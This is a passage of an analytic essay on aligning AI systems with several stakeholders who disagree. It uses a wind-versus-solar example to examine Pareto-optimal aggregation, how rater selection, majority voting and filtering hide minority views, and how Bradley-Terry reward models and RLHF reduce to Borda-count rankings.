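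A method built for one person learns one utility function and keeps it, so it doesn't behave like this. Rain can change the machine's predictions, but it doesn't change how much anyone enjoys cake, so the machine has no reason to divide the cake differently. The robot in the cooperative game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues does revise its view of what the human wants, but it bases those revisions on what the human does, and the weather isn't evidence of what the human wants.

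Averaging Femke's and Douwe's beliefs and utilities into one person beforehand doesn't help either. That person gives rain a probability of 0.5, cares equally about both shares of the cake, and splits it whatever the weather. The averaging removes information the machine needs about which beliefs go with which utilities.

Some of the one-person work carries over. Critch also proved that a Pareto-optimal policy for two people is an optimal policy for one fictional decision-maker. This decision-maker believes that a weighted coin toss has settled whether Femke's forecasts are right and her utility is the one to maximise, or whether both are true of Douwe's. A planning algorithm designed for one person can therefore plan for two, but the developer has to give it each person's utilities paired with that person's beliefs, along with the starting weights. A team that had learned one reward function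 from everybody's pooled behaviour would have none of these inputs.

It may not be desirable for a machine to shift weights like this. Femke and Douwe both like the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the rain. If the true chance of rain is 50%, each of them gets an average of 15 from the bet, less than the 20 they would get from sharing. In Súdwest-Fryslân, a resident who was bad at forecasting electricity prices would gradually lose influence over what happens to the landscape, and few people would think that fair.

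Critch doesn't present Pareto optimality as sufficient. He notes that people might misreport their beliefs to gain influence, and that the model doesn't fit cases where one person has information the other lacks. Critch and Russell add that such an agreement works only if the parties stick to it after the bets are settled, and Douwe might well want to renegotiate after two wet days. Still, the result is a counterexample to the assumption that a solution for one person can be extended to many just by choosing a weight for each person.

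Differences in patience cause a related problem. A standard reinforcement learning agent has a Markovian reward, which depends only on the present situation and action. According to *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), such a reward is not enough when an AI combines the objectives of people who discount the future differently. Suppose Femke values a benefit 10% less for each year she has to wait, while Douwe values it 50% less. If they start with equal weights, a plan made today gives Femke about 95% of the influence over what happens in year five, because by then Douwe has discounted his benefits to almost nothing. To follow that plan, the AI has to keep track of when the plan began. If it reset the weights to equal each year, it would keep abandoning its own plans.

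### Division of labour

Making an AI follow a set of values is an engineering problem, but choosing the values is a political one, over which engineers have no special authority. They can therefore build a method that works for any values, and other people can decide later which ones to use.

Researchers have made this argument themselves. Leike and colleagues call the question of whose preferences an agent should follow the "preference payload", a term that suggests the same technical method could work for any set of preferences. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes "deciding to whom these systems should be aligned" as important to the company's mission but does not discuss it further. Jan Leike co-wrote both texts, so they are weak evidence of how common the view is.

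Gabriel uses the term "simple thesis" for the idea that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load any values afterwards. He doubts it, because how an AI is built may affect which values it can follow. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, so it suits utilitarianism, which aims for the most happiness overall, better than it suits other moral views. Some of these views require only that people have *enough* of certain goods. Others include rights, which forbid certain ways of treating a person however much everyone else would gain.

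Suppose Douwe thinks that people have a right not to live next to a turbine. A developer could represent this as a penalty of 1,000 for every turbine that is too close to a house. But then savings worth 1,001 would justify building one, and Douwe thinks no savings could. Gabriel notes that researchers have developed methods that maximise a reward subject to constraints, but that these methods require somebody to specify every constraint in advance and tend to satisfy the constraints only approximately.

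Leike and colleagues offer a possible answer. They argue that if any behaviour avoids the safety problems they list, some reward function makes such behaviour optimal. For example, a reward function could assign zero reward to any course of events in which a turbine is built next to a house. That would show that reinforcement learning can represent a right, at least when the agent can be certain of respecting it. The agent would still have to learn the right from feedback, and it might not succeed. Leike and colleagues concede that which values the agent is meant to learn might affect how much feedback it needs.

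Part of Gabriel's cautious argument is now dated. He observed in 2020 that Kantian and contractualist theories require an agent to understand reasons, which most systems of the time were far from able to do. Language models now discuss moral reasons fluently, although that doesn't show that their behaviour depends on those reasons.

His other argument, that engineers can't avoid choosing values by having an AI learn them from people, as some hope to, has held up better. Somebody must still decide which people the AI learns from, and whether to exclude those whose behaviour is plainly unethical. This is a political choice, and an engineer who collects the data makes it, perhaps without noticing. A larger dataset can't settle it, because what people do and believe doesn't establish what an AI ought to do.

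Travis LaCroix draws a stronger conclusion in *Relative Principals*, that alignment is a problem of governance more than of engineering. He argues that misalignment can come from a badly specified objective, from people's inability to see what a system is doing, or from conflicts between the people it serves and affects. Fixing one source doesn't guarantee any improvement in the others, so a transparent system that performs almost perfectly can still benefit one group at another's expense. In predictive policing, for example, training a system on past arrests looks like a technical choice, but the communities that the police arrested most often bear the consequences and have the least opportunity to correct the system.

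That conclusion is stronger than it needs to be. An engineer can make progress on getting a system to follow *any* instructions reliably, and residents with opposing values would both benefit. Gabriel himself keeps part of the simple thesis as a design goal when he says researchers should try to build AI compatible with many sets of values. But they have to aim for that from the start, which means knowing roughly what those values are.

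### A shared core

Almost everyone wants to avoid catastrophes such as human extinction. If advanced AI could cause one, preventing it matters far more than anything people disagree about. Researchers can therefore use one value system that contains the values people share and leave the disagreements for later.

This argument is a reconstruction from definitions and examples that set humanity against a dangerous AI. Gabriel describes a similar position, which he calls minimalist, in which AI is tied to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes. A maximalist would want AI to follow the best values.

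There is some evidence for a shared core of values. Gabriel points out that people from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have all found grounds for human rights. He also cites a study of 84 documents on AI ethics by Jobin and colleagues (2019), which found that they converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy.

Jobin and colleagues also found that the documents differed widely in how they interpreted the principles, whom they applied them to, and how they proposed to implement them, so the shared wording overstates how much they agree. Some of the convergence may also reflect who wrote the documents, since private companies produced the largest share and Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were underrepresented.

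A shared core also leaves most decisions open. Femke and Douwe agree that nobody should die in a blackout, but both the wind farm and the rooftop panels meet that requirement. Gabriel describes a trade-off in which rights not to be harmed have wide support but only rule things out, while rights to goods and services would give an AI more guidance but have less support around the world.

A more serious objection is that disagreement can make a catastrophe more likely. Critch imagines two nations deciding whether to build a very powerful AI together. Both want to avoid disaster, but if they can't find a policy for the AI that both accept, they may build separate systems and race each other, which leaves each with less time to make its own system safe. Anyone who thinks preventing catastrophe matters most therefore has a reason to study disagreement now.

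The argument is still right that an AI nobody can control is bad for all sides. But it helps much less with the AI systems people already use, because most decisions those systems make have nothing to do with extinction.

### Delegation

One argument for starting with a single value system is that an AI never needs more than one. A lawyer serves a client and an employee serves an employer, while courts, markets and elections deal with conflicts between the parties. If AI systems take over this kind of work, each one needs only to serve its principal, the person or organisation that gives it instructions, and the same institutions can deal with the conflicts.

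This argument is a reconstruction from definitions of alignment that mention one operator, and none of the works discussed here sets it out in full. On AXRP, Christiano described a future in which AI systems do "all the things humans currently do for each other", which suggests a world of assistants and contractors. Gabriel describes a related vision in which the AI only carries out a principal's orders.

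If the argument works, one value system per AI would be the right permanent arrangement, not just a temporary simplification. It would also respect pluralism, because Femke and Douwe could each have an assistant with their own values, and nobody would have to average the two sets.

But an assistant that serves Femke faithfully can harm Douwe. Gabriel notes that people have preferences about how others behave, including their sexuality and private lives, and that some people want others to suffer. The law forbids many of the resulting harms, but usually acts after the damage is done. It also depends on victims being able to find out what happened and afford to complain. An AI that acts quickly and on a large scale makes both less likely than a human employee does.

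A defender of delegation could require every assistant to obey the law and avoid harming others. Gabriel considers combinations of this kind, such as following a person's wishes subject to John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to act unless they harm someone else. This is sensible, but the AI would then follow public rules as well as its principal's values. Someone would have to write those rules for people who disagree about what counts as harm, such as Douwe, who may see a turbine on the horizon as a harm, and Femke, who doesn't.

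The comparison with lawyers also fails when one model serves millions of people. Femke and Douwe have different lawyers with different habits, but their AI assistants may be copies of one model, and whatever the developer's training made it favour will affect the advice both get. Individual instructions can change some of this. Gabriel compares the situation to the internet, whose basic design and protocols still matter everywhere despite governments' efforts to shape how people use it locally.

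Finally, some jobs, such as setting a municipality's energy policy, can't be split between separate assistants. Critch gives the example of a couple who buy one household robot. Critch and Russell add office software that a whole team controls and a security system that several companies or nations share. The people involved could each buy their own system, but Critch warns that this could cause "domestic disputes between domestic robots".

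### Cost

Human feedback is expensive, and every additional value system needs more of it. Developers who spend more than their competitors risk losing business. A single score also lets developers compare two models quickly. They therefore have good reason to build one model with one score.

Researchers state parts of this argument. Leike and colleagues want aligned agents to cost no more and perform no worse than others, so that nobody has an incentive to build unaligned ones. Gabriel and Ghazavi note that feedback takes time and attention, so designers use simpler substitutes. Neither paper gives these concerns as a reason to use only one value system, so that conclusion is a reconstruction.

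OpenAI reported in 2022 that training its InstructGPT language models with human feedback took about 20,000 hours of feedback and less than 2% of the computing power it had used to pretrain GPT-3, the model they started from. People preferred the results to those of a pretrained model 100 times larger.

These figures can support either side. Ten versions of InstructGPT for ten groups would have needed less than 20% of the original computing power, which is affordable for a company that has already paid for the other 100%. Feedback would have been the bigger problem. If each group had supplied its own from scratch, the total would have risen to about 200,000 hours, or 100 people working full-time for a year. In practice the groups could have shared much of it, since people with different politics still agree that a summary should be accurate. The real extra cost depends on how much they disagree,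 and a developer who never collects separate feedback won't find that out. (The figures are four years old, and costs have changed since.)

Cheap measurement can also miss problems. Gabriel and Ghazavi give the example of a designer who saves time by evaluating a cleaning robot only on visible dirt. This makes the robot more likely to go wrong in ways the test doesn't detect, such as leaving dirt under the furniture. A single score for a model's answers can mislead in the same way. Suppose one model scores 80 with Femke's neighbours and 80 with Douwe's, while another scores 95 and 65. Both average 80, so a developer who saves money by checking only the average won't see that the second model serves Douwe's neighbours worse.

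## What stakeholders disagree about, and how data collection hides it

Two groups of stakeholders could score the same answer differently for at least five reasons. They may prioritise values differently, interpret a shared value differently, disagree about the facts, disagree about whose interests count, or make mistakes. The right response depends on the reason, but the scores alone don't show which one applies.

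### Telling the sources of disagreement apart

Suppose again that Femke picks the wind farm and Douwe picks rooftop panels.

Femke and Douwe may differ in *priorities*, with Femke putting cost first and Douwe landscape. Questions about trade-offs would show this. If both think turbines spoil the horizon, Femke would give up the wind farm once its cost score fell from 0.8 to below 0.2, while Douwe would choose panels even if the wind farm had a perfect cost score of 1.

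If they differ in *interpretation*, both may put landscape first, but Femke thinks a single site spares the countryside, while Douwe thinks turbines spoil the horizon. A researcher can detect this by asking them to rate each option on landscape alone.

A difference in *factual beliefs* can look like either of these. Suppose both put cost first and dislike the look of turbines, but Douwe expects expensive repairs and so gives wind −0.2 on cost instead of 0.8. Wind then scores −0.30 for him, below panels at 0.00. A researcher could ask what he would choose if repairs were cheap. If he would choose wind, the disagreement is factual. Showing him an official cost estimate is a weaker test, because he may not trust it.

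They may also disagree about *whose interests count*. Perhaps Femke considers only the residents, while Douwe also considers the birds that the turbines would kill. We can test this by changing who is harmed and keeping everything else the same. If Douwe would accept turbines that birds reliably avoid, his concern for the birds explains his vote.

Finally, Douwe may have made an *error*, such as clicking the wrong box. Asking him again or asking for his reasons would usually reveal it. *VariErr NLI* (2024) does both. Its raters judge whether one sentence follows from another, explain their labels and later check them. A label counts as an error if the rater who gave it later rejects it. In *Value preferences estimation and disambiguation in hybrid participatory systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues proposed a system that questions participants whose choices conflict with their stated motivations,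 which could also catch some slips. But a changed answer doesn't prove that the earlier one was a mistake, since Douwe may have changed his mind or never had a strong view. *VariErr NLI* acknowledges that researchers still lack a theory for telling error from reasonable variation.

The formal definition of a value system does not separately represent factual beliefs or views about whose interests count. The numbers that represent Douwe's value interpretations reflect both his forecast about repairs and his concern for birds. A method that learned only those numbers would treat a mistaken forecast as part of his values and keep acting on it after he learned it was wrong.

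### How much people disagree

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) largely removed factual disagreement by design. Its website showed people a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups the car should spare. The scenarios presented every death as certain and varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age and whether they were crossing the road legally. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

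The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Even so, respondents spared the old rather than the young in roughly 25% of choices, against 75% for the young (a difference of 49 percentage points). This doesn't mean that a quarter of people favour the old, because the scenarios also varied in other ways and some respondents may have clicked carelessly.

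Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by their average preferences and found three clusters. People in the "Southern" cluster (Latin America, France and some places with French influence) had a much weaker preference for humans over pets. This looks like a disagreement about whose interests count, or at least about how much they count. The preference for the young was weaker in the "Eastern" cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

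Among the 492,921 respondents who gave personal details, no characteristic, such as gender, income or religiosity, reversed any average preference. Awad and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging, as would anyone hoping for a shared core of values. But two groups can both favour the young on average while each contains many people who don't. The respondents also chose to take part, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries.

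In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied disagreement about language models by having 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, hold 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. They encouraged participants to bring up their values and controversial subjects. Participants rated up to four answers to each opening message, from different models, on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

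The most popular model among the American participants had a 45% probability of giving the answer a participant rated highest, compared with about 25% by chance, but most of the time people preferred a different answer. Differences in subject matter don't fully explain this disagreement. When religious and non-religious participants asked almost the same question, such as whether God exists, they still preferred different answers.

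Participants also disagreed about whether a language model's alignment with their values matters. They rated its importance 54 out of 100 on average, with answers spread widely on both sides, compared with 86 to 89 for factuality, fluency and helpfulness. The models are long out of date. The participants were all English speakers and skewed white, Western and educated, so a broader sample might well have disagreed more.

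The best evidence on why raters disagree about answers to ordinary requests comes from *Diverging Preferences* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), who obtained the individual ratings behind two datasets previously released only with combined ratings. MultiPref has four raters for each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of about 12,000. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference.

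Three of the researchers then worked through 50 disagreements from each dataset and recorded the causes, of which a single disagreement could have several:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

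Factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. Although the sample is small, this is good evidence that not all disagreement is carelessness, but much weaker evidence of moral disagreement. One pair consisted of a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and a preference between them is little evidence of anyone's values. Moral disagreement does appear in the safety category, where one pair consisted of a refusal and a compliant answer to a request about physically disciplining a pet. The amount of moral disagreement in a dataset depends on the requests it includes.

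A sixth kind of disagreement comes from unclear requests, which raters with the same values can interpret differently. A user who tells a model to pretend to be a database server might want a description of one or an imitation of one. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates missing information of this kind from disagreement between stakeholders. A clarifying question can resolve the first but usually not the second.

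The largest recent study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), gave people answers that did differ in values. It surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday prompts, each with a balanced answer, a language model's default answer and two answers that leaned in opposite directions. On most prompts, those two leaned towards traditional and secular values, or towards security and self-expression.

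Participants' average scores clustered around "balanced", but in every country a substantial share leaned clearly in each direction. Some of that spread is chance, because each participant saw only about seven prompts on each dimension, if the prompts were evenly divided. A person choosing at random among the three designed answers would look strongly traditional or strongly secular about a quarter of the time. The comparison with 21 language models is more informative. All the models' English answers leaned secular and towards self-expression, and the models' range covered only 41% of participants' scores. Those models are now old, but the finding matters for how developers collect data.

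### What each step of data collection removes

To train a language model on human judgements, a developer shows people several answers to a prompt and records which one they prefer. At each step, the developer can lose some of the disagreement that the studies above measured.

Raters can express a preference only if the answers they are shown differ on it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith and others would like a secular one, but if every reply is secular, their choices can't show this difference. When the researchers sampled sets of four answers in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer. Asking one model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

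The researchers also tested whether a model could learn a given set of values from each kind of data. Models fine-tuned on the usual answers beat the originals only about as often as chance would predict, while those fine-tuned on the more diverse answers won about 70–90% of the time. A language model, rather than people, chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the test shows more about what a model can learn from the data than about what people would like.

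When developers choose raters, they lose any disagreement between those raters and people outside the pool. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), many preference judgements come from very small groups, sometimes within the developer's own organisation. In one pool it describes, 89.1% of raters were male and the median age was 26. HH, an influential dataset of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, has 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters. Even a random sample of 115 people would have a 31% chance of including nobody who held a given view shared by 1% of the population.

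Kirk and colleagues simulated the effects of this choice by letting panels of participants pick their favourite model and then measuring how well it suited everyone else. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that people liked less. Models picked by panels of 100 white Americans seemed to suit the American sample as a whole slightly better than those picked by representative panels of 100, but they suited non-white participants less well.

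Guidelines tell raters what counts as a good answer, which removes disagreement about what "good" means. If they say that a helpful answer is a thorough one, a rater who finds short answers more helpful will still choose the long one. The data then appear to show that people agree about helpfulness, when they were only following the same guideline. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave no definition of a good answer, which preserves people's own standards but makes it harder to know what each rating means.

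A developer may remove raters who often disagree with the rest because it assumes they are careless. Suppose that half the questions are uncontroversial and that 30% of raters hold a minority view on the other half. A careful rater from the majority agrees with another randomly chosen rater 85% of the time, and a careful rater from the minority 65% of the time. A rater who shares the majority's views but guesses on four questions out of seven also agrees 65% of the time. If the developer removes every rater whose agreement rate is below 70%, it removes the guesser and the entire minority.

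The developer could tell the careful dissenter from the guesser by looking at the uncontroversial questions separately. The dissenter agrees with the others on all of these, and the guesser agrees on about 71%.

*RE-PO* (2025) describes a gentler form of screening, which estimates how reliable each rater is and gives less weight to those it estimates to be less reliable. In a test on MultiPref, with 227 raters, the method raised one model's win rate on a benchmark from 39.3% to 44.4%, and the improvement held up with a different automatic judge. The method therefore seems to produce answers that automatic judges prefer. But a careful rater with unusual preferences could also look unreliable, so the result doesn't show that the raters who lost influence were careless.

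**Taking a majority label.** When several people rate the same item, developers commonly keep only the answer that most of them chose. Suppose that 30% of raters hold a minority view and the developer assigns raters to items at random. The minority wins a three-person vote if all three raters hold its view or exactly two do:

$$0.3^3 + 3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 = 0.216$$

With five raters, the figure falls to 16.3%. If the developer asked one person about each of 1,000 items, about 300 labels would reflect the minority view. With five people per item, the developer would pay for 5,000 judgements and get about 163 such labels. The extra ratings contain more information about disagreement, but the developer discards it by keeping only each item's majority label.

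Averages lose information too, since scores of 1 and 5 have the same mean as two scores of 3. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for publishing every rater's judgements, and reports that HelpSteer2 originally came with only mean scores.

**Discarding split items.** Some developers go further and delete the items on which raters disagree most. The first release of HelpSteer2 left such items out, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues note. If a developer asks five people and keeps an item only when at least four agree, the 30% view survives in just 5.5% of the labels that remain:

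| Rule | Items kept | Kept labels that reflect the 30% view |
|---|---|---|
| One rater per item | 100% | 30.0% |
| Majority of three | 100% | 21.6% |
| Majority of five | 100% | 16.3% |
| At least four of five agree | 56% | 5.5% |
| All five agree | 17% | 1.4% |

This rule also removes whole subjects, since it is much more likely to drop a question about turbines than one about spelling. Bao and colleagues object that such filtering teaches models to imitate a consensus that doesn't exist.

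Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters. *TaP* (2025) reports that, in a test of 300 items, human raters agreed with each other almost 80% of the time and language models more than 90% of the time. *TaP* concludes that the models reliably reflect human preferences, because they agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. That may be true of the typical preference, but the models vary less than people do, so a dataset they label will understate human disagreement.

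Asking one person about each item avoids the shrinkage in the table but still hides disagreement. HH has one rater per prompt and doesn't identify the raters, so nobody can tell whether two labels differ because the raters differ or because the questions do. PRISM also has one rater per prompt, but it links each rating to a detailed profile of the rater. The Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues released alongside their survey, has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the same five countries, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Raters also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons, which could help researchers separate differences in values from mistakes.

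### When averaging out disagreement is right

Majority voting can be defended as a way to correct raters' mistakes. If each rater has a 30% chance of error, a five-person majority is wrong only 16.3% of the time, and if the chance is 20%, less than 6% of the time. The same calculation applies when 30% of raters hold a minority view, which voting then suppresses, so whether voting helps depends on whether the 30% represents error or disagreement.

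Voting works well when the question has an answer that doesn't depend on who is answering, each rater is more likely than not to get it right, and their mistakes are largely independent. An example is whether an AI has named the correct capital of France. Voting doesn't help if most raters share a false belief, for instance because they all read the same wrong estimate of turbine prices. Adding raters would then make the wrong answer more likely to win.

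Deciding what to do is harder when a question mixes facts and values, as energy policy does. A developer could average people's forecasts of electricity prices without averaging their priorities, but only by collecting the two separately. Asking people to choose between wind power and rooftop solar doesn't separate their forecasts from their priorities.

A group sometimes has to make a single decision even when its members disagree and none of them is mistaken. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* gives the example of a court, which must issue one binding ruling. The municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân may also have to choose between wind and rooftop solar, but it can count the votes, act on the result and still record how many people voted the other way and why. A developer who deletes the individual ratings can't later find out whether the outvoted raters were mistaken or wanted something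 else.

### People nobody asked

All of these methods work on collected judgements. Paris's 2023 participatory budget vote had 137,622 participants and did not record the views of the city's other 1.96 million or so residents. If 60% of participants supported a project, support across the whole city could have been anywhere between 4% and 97%. The true figure was probably far from either extreme, but the votes alone can't show what it was.

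More votes wouldn't necessarily solve this, because the people who take part may differ from those who don't. Abia and colleagues cite research suggesting that participants tend to be wealthier, but say more studies are needed. They propose correcting the bias with a value system that represents the whole society, and cite earlier work by Serramia and others as evidence that this can largely satisfy both participants and non-participants.

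That earlier work, *Value Alignment in Participatory Budgeting* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2023), used real votes from Barcelona and Warsaw. It gave every possible package of projects two scores. One was the total number of votes for the projects in the package, and the other was how well those projects matched a list of values, each weighted by how much the city government spent on it. In Barcelona, for example, ecology had a weight of 0.119 and sport 0.014. A project got the full weight of every value it was related to. The method then chose the package with the highest product of the two scores, called the Nash product, which gives little credit to a package that does very badly on either score.

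The compromise packages came very close to the maximum in both votes and value score. In Barcelona, they averaged 98.3% of the maximum votes and 96.6% of the maximum value score. In Warsaw, the averages were 97.3% and 96.5%. In Barcelona's Sants district, the package with the most votes included a "superblock" that restricts traffic. The rule replaced the superblock with a plan to pedestrianise a street, which reduced the votes by 1.8% and raised the value score from 86.6% to 90.5% of the maximum.

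These figures are weaker evidence about non-participants than they seem. Serramia and colleagues inferred the values of people who hadn't voted from government spending, rather than asking them, and argued that an elected government can legitimately speak for them. That is a reasonable view of democracy, but it doesn't show that those people would be satisfied. Spending is also a rough measure of values. Healthcare got a weight of only 0.012, lower than sport, which more likely reflects what the city pays for than how much its residents care about their health.

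The two scores also tend to rise together because both are summed over all the projects in a package, so a package with more projects usually does better on both. The actual procedure in Sants funded the most popular projects in order until the money ran out. It achieved only 60.4% of the possible votes and 24% of the possible value score, mainly because a few expensive projects used up most of the budget. Choosing a better combination by votes alone would have raised the value score to 86.6%, so most of the improvement did not depend on adding values.

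Serramia and colleagues show that a city can give weight to something besides participants' votes without overriding those votes. To find out whether this serves the people who didn't vote, the city would have to ask some of them. A random sample of a few hundred would be enough to check whether their priorities resemble those in the budget.

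## What a reward model learns when people disagree

A developer can keep every rating and still lose the disagreement in training, because a reward model normally gives each answer a single score. Suppose Súdwest-Fryslân trains an assistant to draft its energy advice, and residents compare two drafts. Draft A recommends the wind farm and draft B recommends rooftop panels. The 60% who think like Femke choose A, and the 40% who think like Douwe choose B.

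### From choices to a score

The developer trains the reward model, usually itself a language model, to give each answer a score *r* that predicts people's choices. The standard way to turn scores into predictions is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(r(B)-r(A))}$$

The model predicts an even split when A and B have equal scores, and predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time when A's score is 1 higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 60% of those choices went to A, the best fit puts A's score ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above B's.

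The formula has no term for who is choosing. It describes one person who values the drafts at *r*(A) and *r*(B) and sometimes, by chance, picks the one they value less. If Femke's side always chooses A and Douwe's side always chooses B, A's lead is 0.41, the same as for a single resident who chose A six times out of ten. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this imaginary resident a "mythical user".

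In the last step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains the assistant to score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the original model was equally likely to write A or B, and the penalty has weight λ, the best policy under this objective has odds of

$$\frac{P(\text{writes } A)}{P(\text{writes } B)} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

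A weight of 1 would reproduce the residents' 60–40 split. But developers typically use weights between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025). At 0.1, the odds in favour of wind are about 58 to 1, so the assistant recommends it 98% of the time. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same optimum.

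### Strong and weak preferences

Now suppose that A is worth 1 more than B to each person on Femke's side, who would save a little money, and 5 less than B to each person on Douwe's side, who would live beside the turbines. Average welfare is lower under A:

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 5 = -1.4$$

The reward model still puts A ahead by 0.41, and it would do so even if Douwe's side lost 50 instead of 5, because each resident would choose the same way. More data can't fix this. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with an unlimited number of them.

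"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" gives the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns from their feedback to mention the grants less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but some of the others never find out how they could afford to go.

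One can argue for ignoring how strongly people hold their preferences. Elections do so, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Pooled comparisons also rank answers by average utility, under mild conditions, if each person's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Careless raters produce roughly this kind of random noise. Disagreement about the turbines is different because the large losses all fall on one side and concern the same draft.

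Some information about intensity survives if people make more mistakes when they care less. Suppose each resident chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using their own utilities. People on Femke's side then choose A 73% of the time, and people on Douwe's side choose it less than 1% of the time. A wins only 44% of all comparisons, so the reward model correctly ranks B first. But if A were worth 2 more than B to Femke's side, A would win 53% of comparisons, even though choosing it would still lower average welfare by 0.8. Douwe's side already chooses B almost every time, so its choices can't show how much more it stands to lose.

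A developer could ask people directly how strong their preferences are. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model trained to predict numerical utilities instead of choices converges on the average, but in practice this requires Femke and Douwe to use the rating scale in the same way. *ResponseRank* (2025) tests indirect measures of preference strength on the MultiPref dataset. Using agreement between raters as a sign of strength raised accuracy on a standard test of reward models by 3 percentage points, while using response times did not help. Agreement is a poor measure in the energy case, though, because it would make a 60–40 split look like a weak preference when two fifths of the residents feel strongly.

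### Why the score depends on what else people compared

Suppose that the municipality adds draft C, which recommends waiting five years. Femke's side ranks the drafts A, B, C and Douwe's side ranks them B, C, A. If the developer samples all three pairs equally often, the win rates and the fitted scores are as follows:

| Draft | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
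|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wind) | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.00 |
| B (roofs) | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C (wait) | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

When the data covered only A and B, A got the higher score. With the third option included, B does, although nobody has changed their mind. The scores now imply that 58% of residents prefer B to A, when in fact 60% prefer A. No set of three scores can match all three win rates, and the best-fitting scores reverse this one to match the other two more closely.

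The average win rate is a version of the Borda count, an old voting rule under which each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled preference learning always ranks answers by this count. This is because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one (B's is 0.7, the average of 0.58 against A and 0.82 against C). An answer's predicted win rate rises with its score, so the answer that won more often must have the higher score.

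The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. It also adds a small penalty on large scores to guarantee that a best fit exists. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to DPO and to uneven sampling, where an answer's win rate gives more weight to the answers it was compared with more often.

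B can be defended, because it is nobody's last choice, whereas A is the last choice of 40%. But the result depends on how often C appeared in the sampled drafts. If C makes up less than a fifth of them, and A and B share the rest equally, A comes first. Whether the municipality recommends wind could therefore depend on how often a developer happened to include a draft that nobody ranks first.

Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in survey data. The Pew Research Center had asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car, offering four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Shirali and colleagues treated the answers as competing options and estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each. The third answer had the highest Borda count, while the fourth had the highest average reward. A modest change in how often each answer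 appeared in comparisons changed the Borda winner.

Borda can also give the top score to an answer that nobody likes much. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value the short summary at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The rest value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each average 1.33, and the medium one averages 1. But if users choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either of the others, so it gets the highest Borda score.

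Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who understand the rule can exploit it. If slightly more than a third of Femke's side falsely claimed to prefer waiting to rooftop panels, the panels' average win rate would fall below 0.6 and the reward model would rank wind first.

### Requirements from voting theory

Social choice theorists often judge voting rules by whether they satisfy certain requirements, called axioms. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of them to reward learning. Pareto optimality here means that the reward model respects every unanimous preference. Pairwise majority consistency means that if the majority's preferences on all the pairs form a ranking that the reward model can produce, it must produce that ranking.

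The fitted scores in the energy example violate the second requirement. Majorities prefer A to B, A to C, and B to C, which gives the ranking A, B, C, but the scores put B first. The Borda count does satisfy Pareto optimality, which is why B outranks C.

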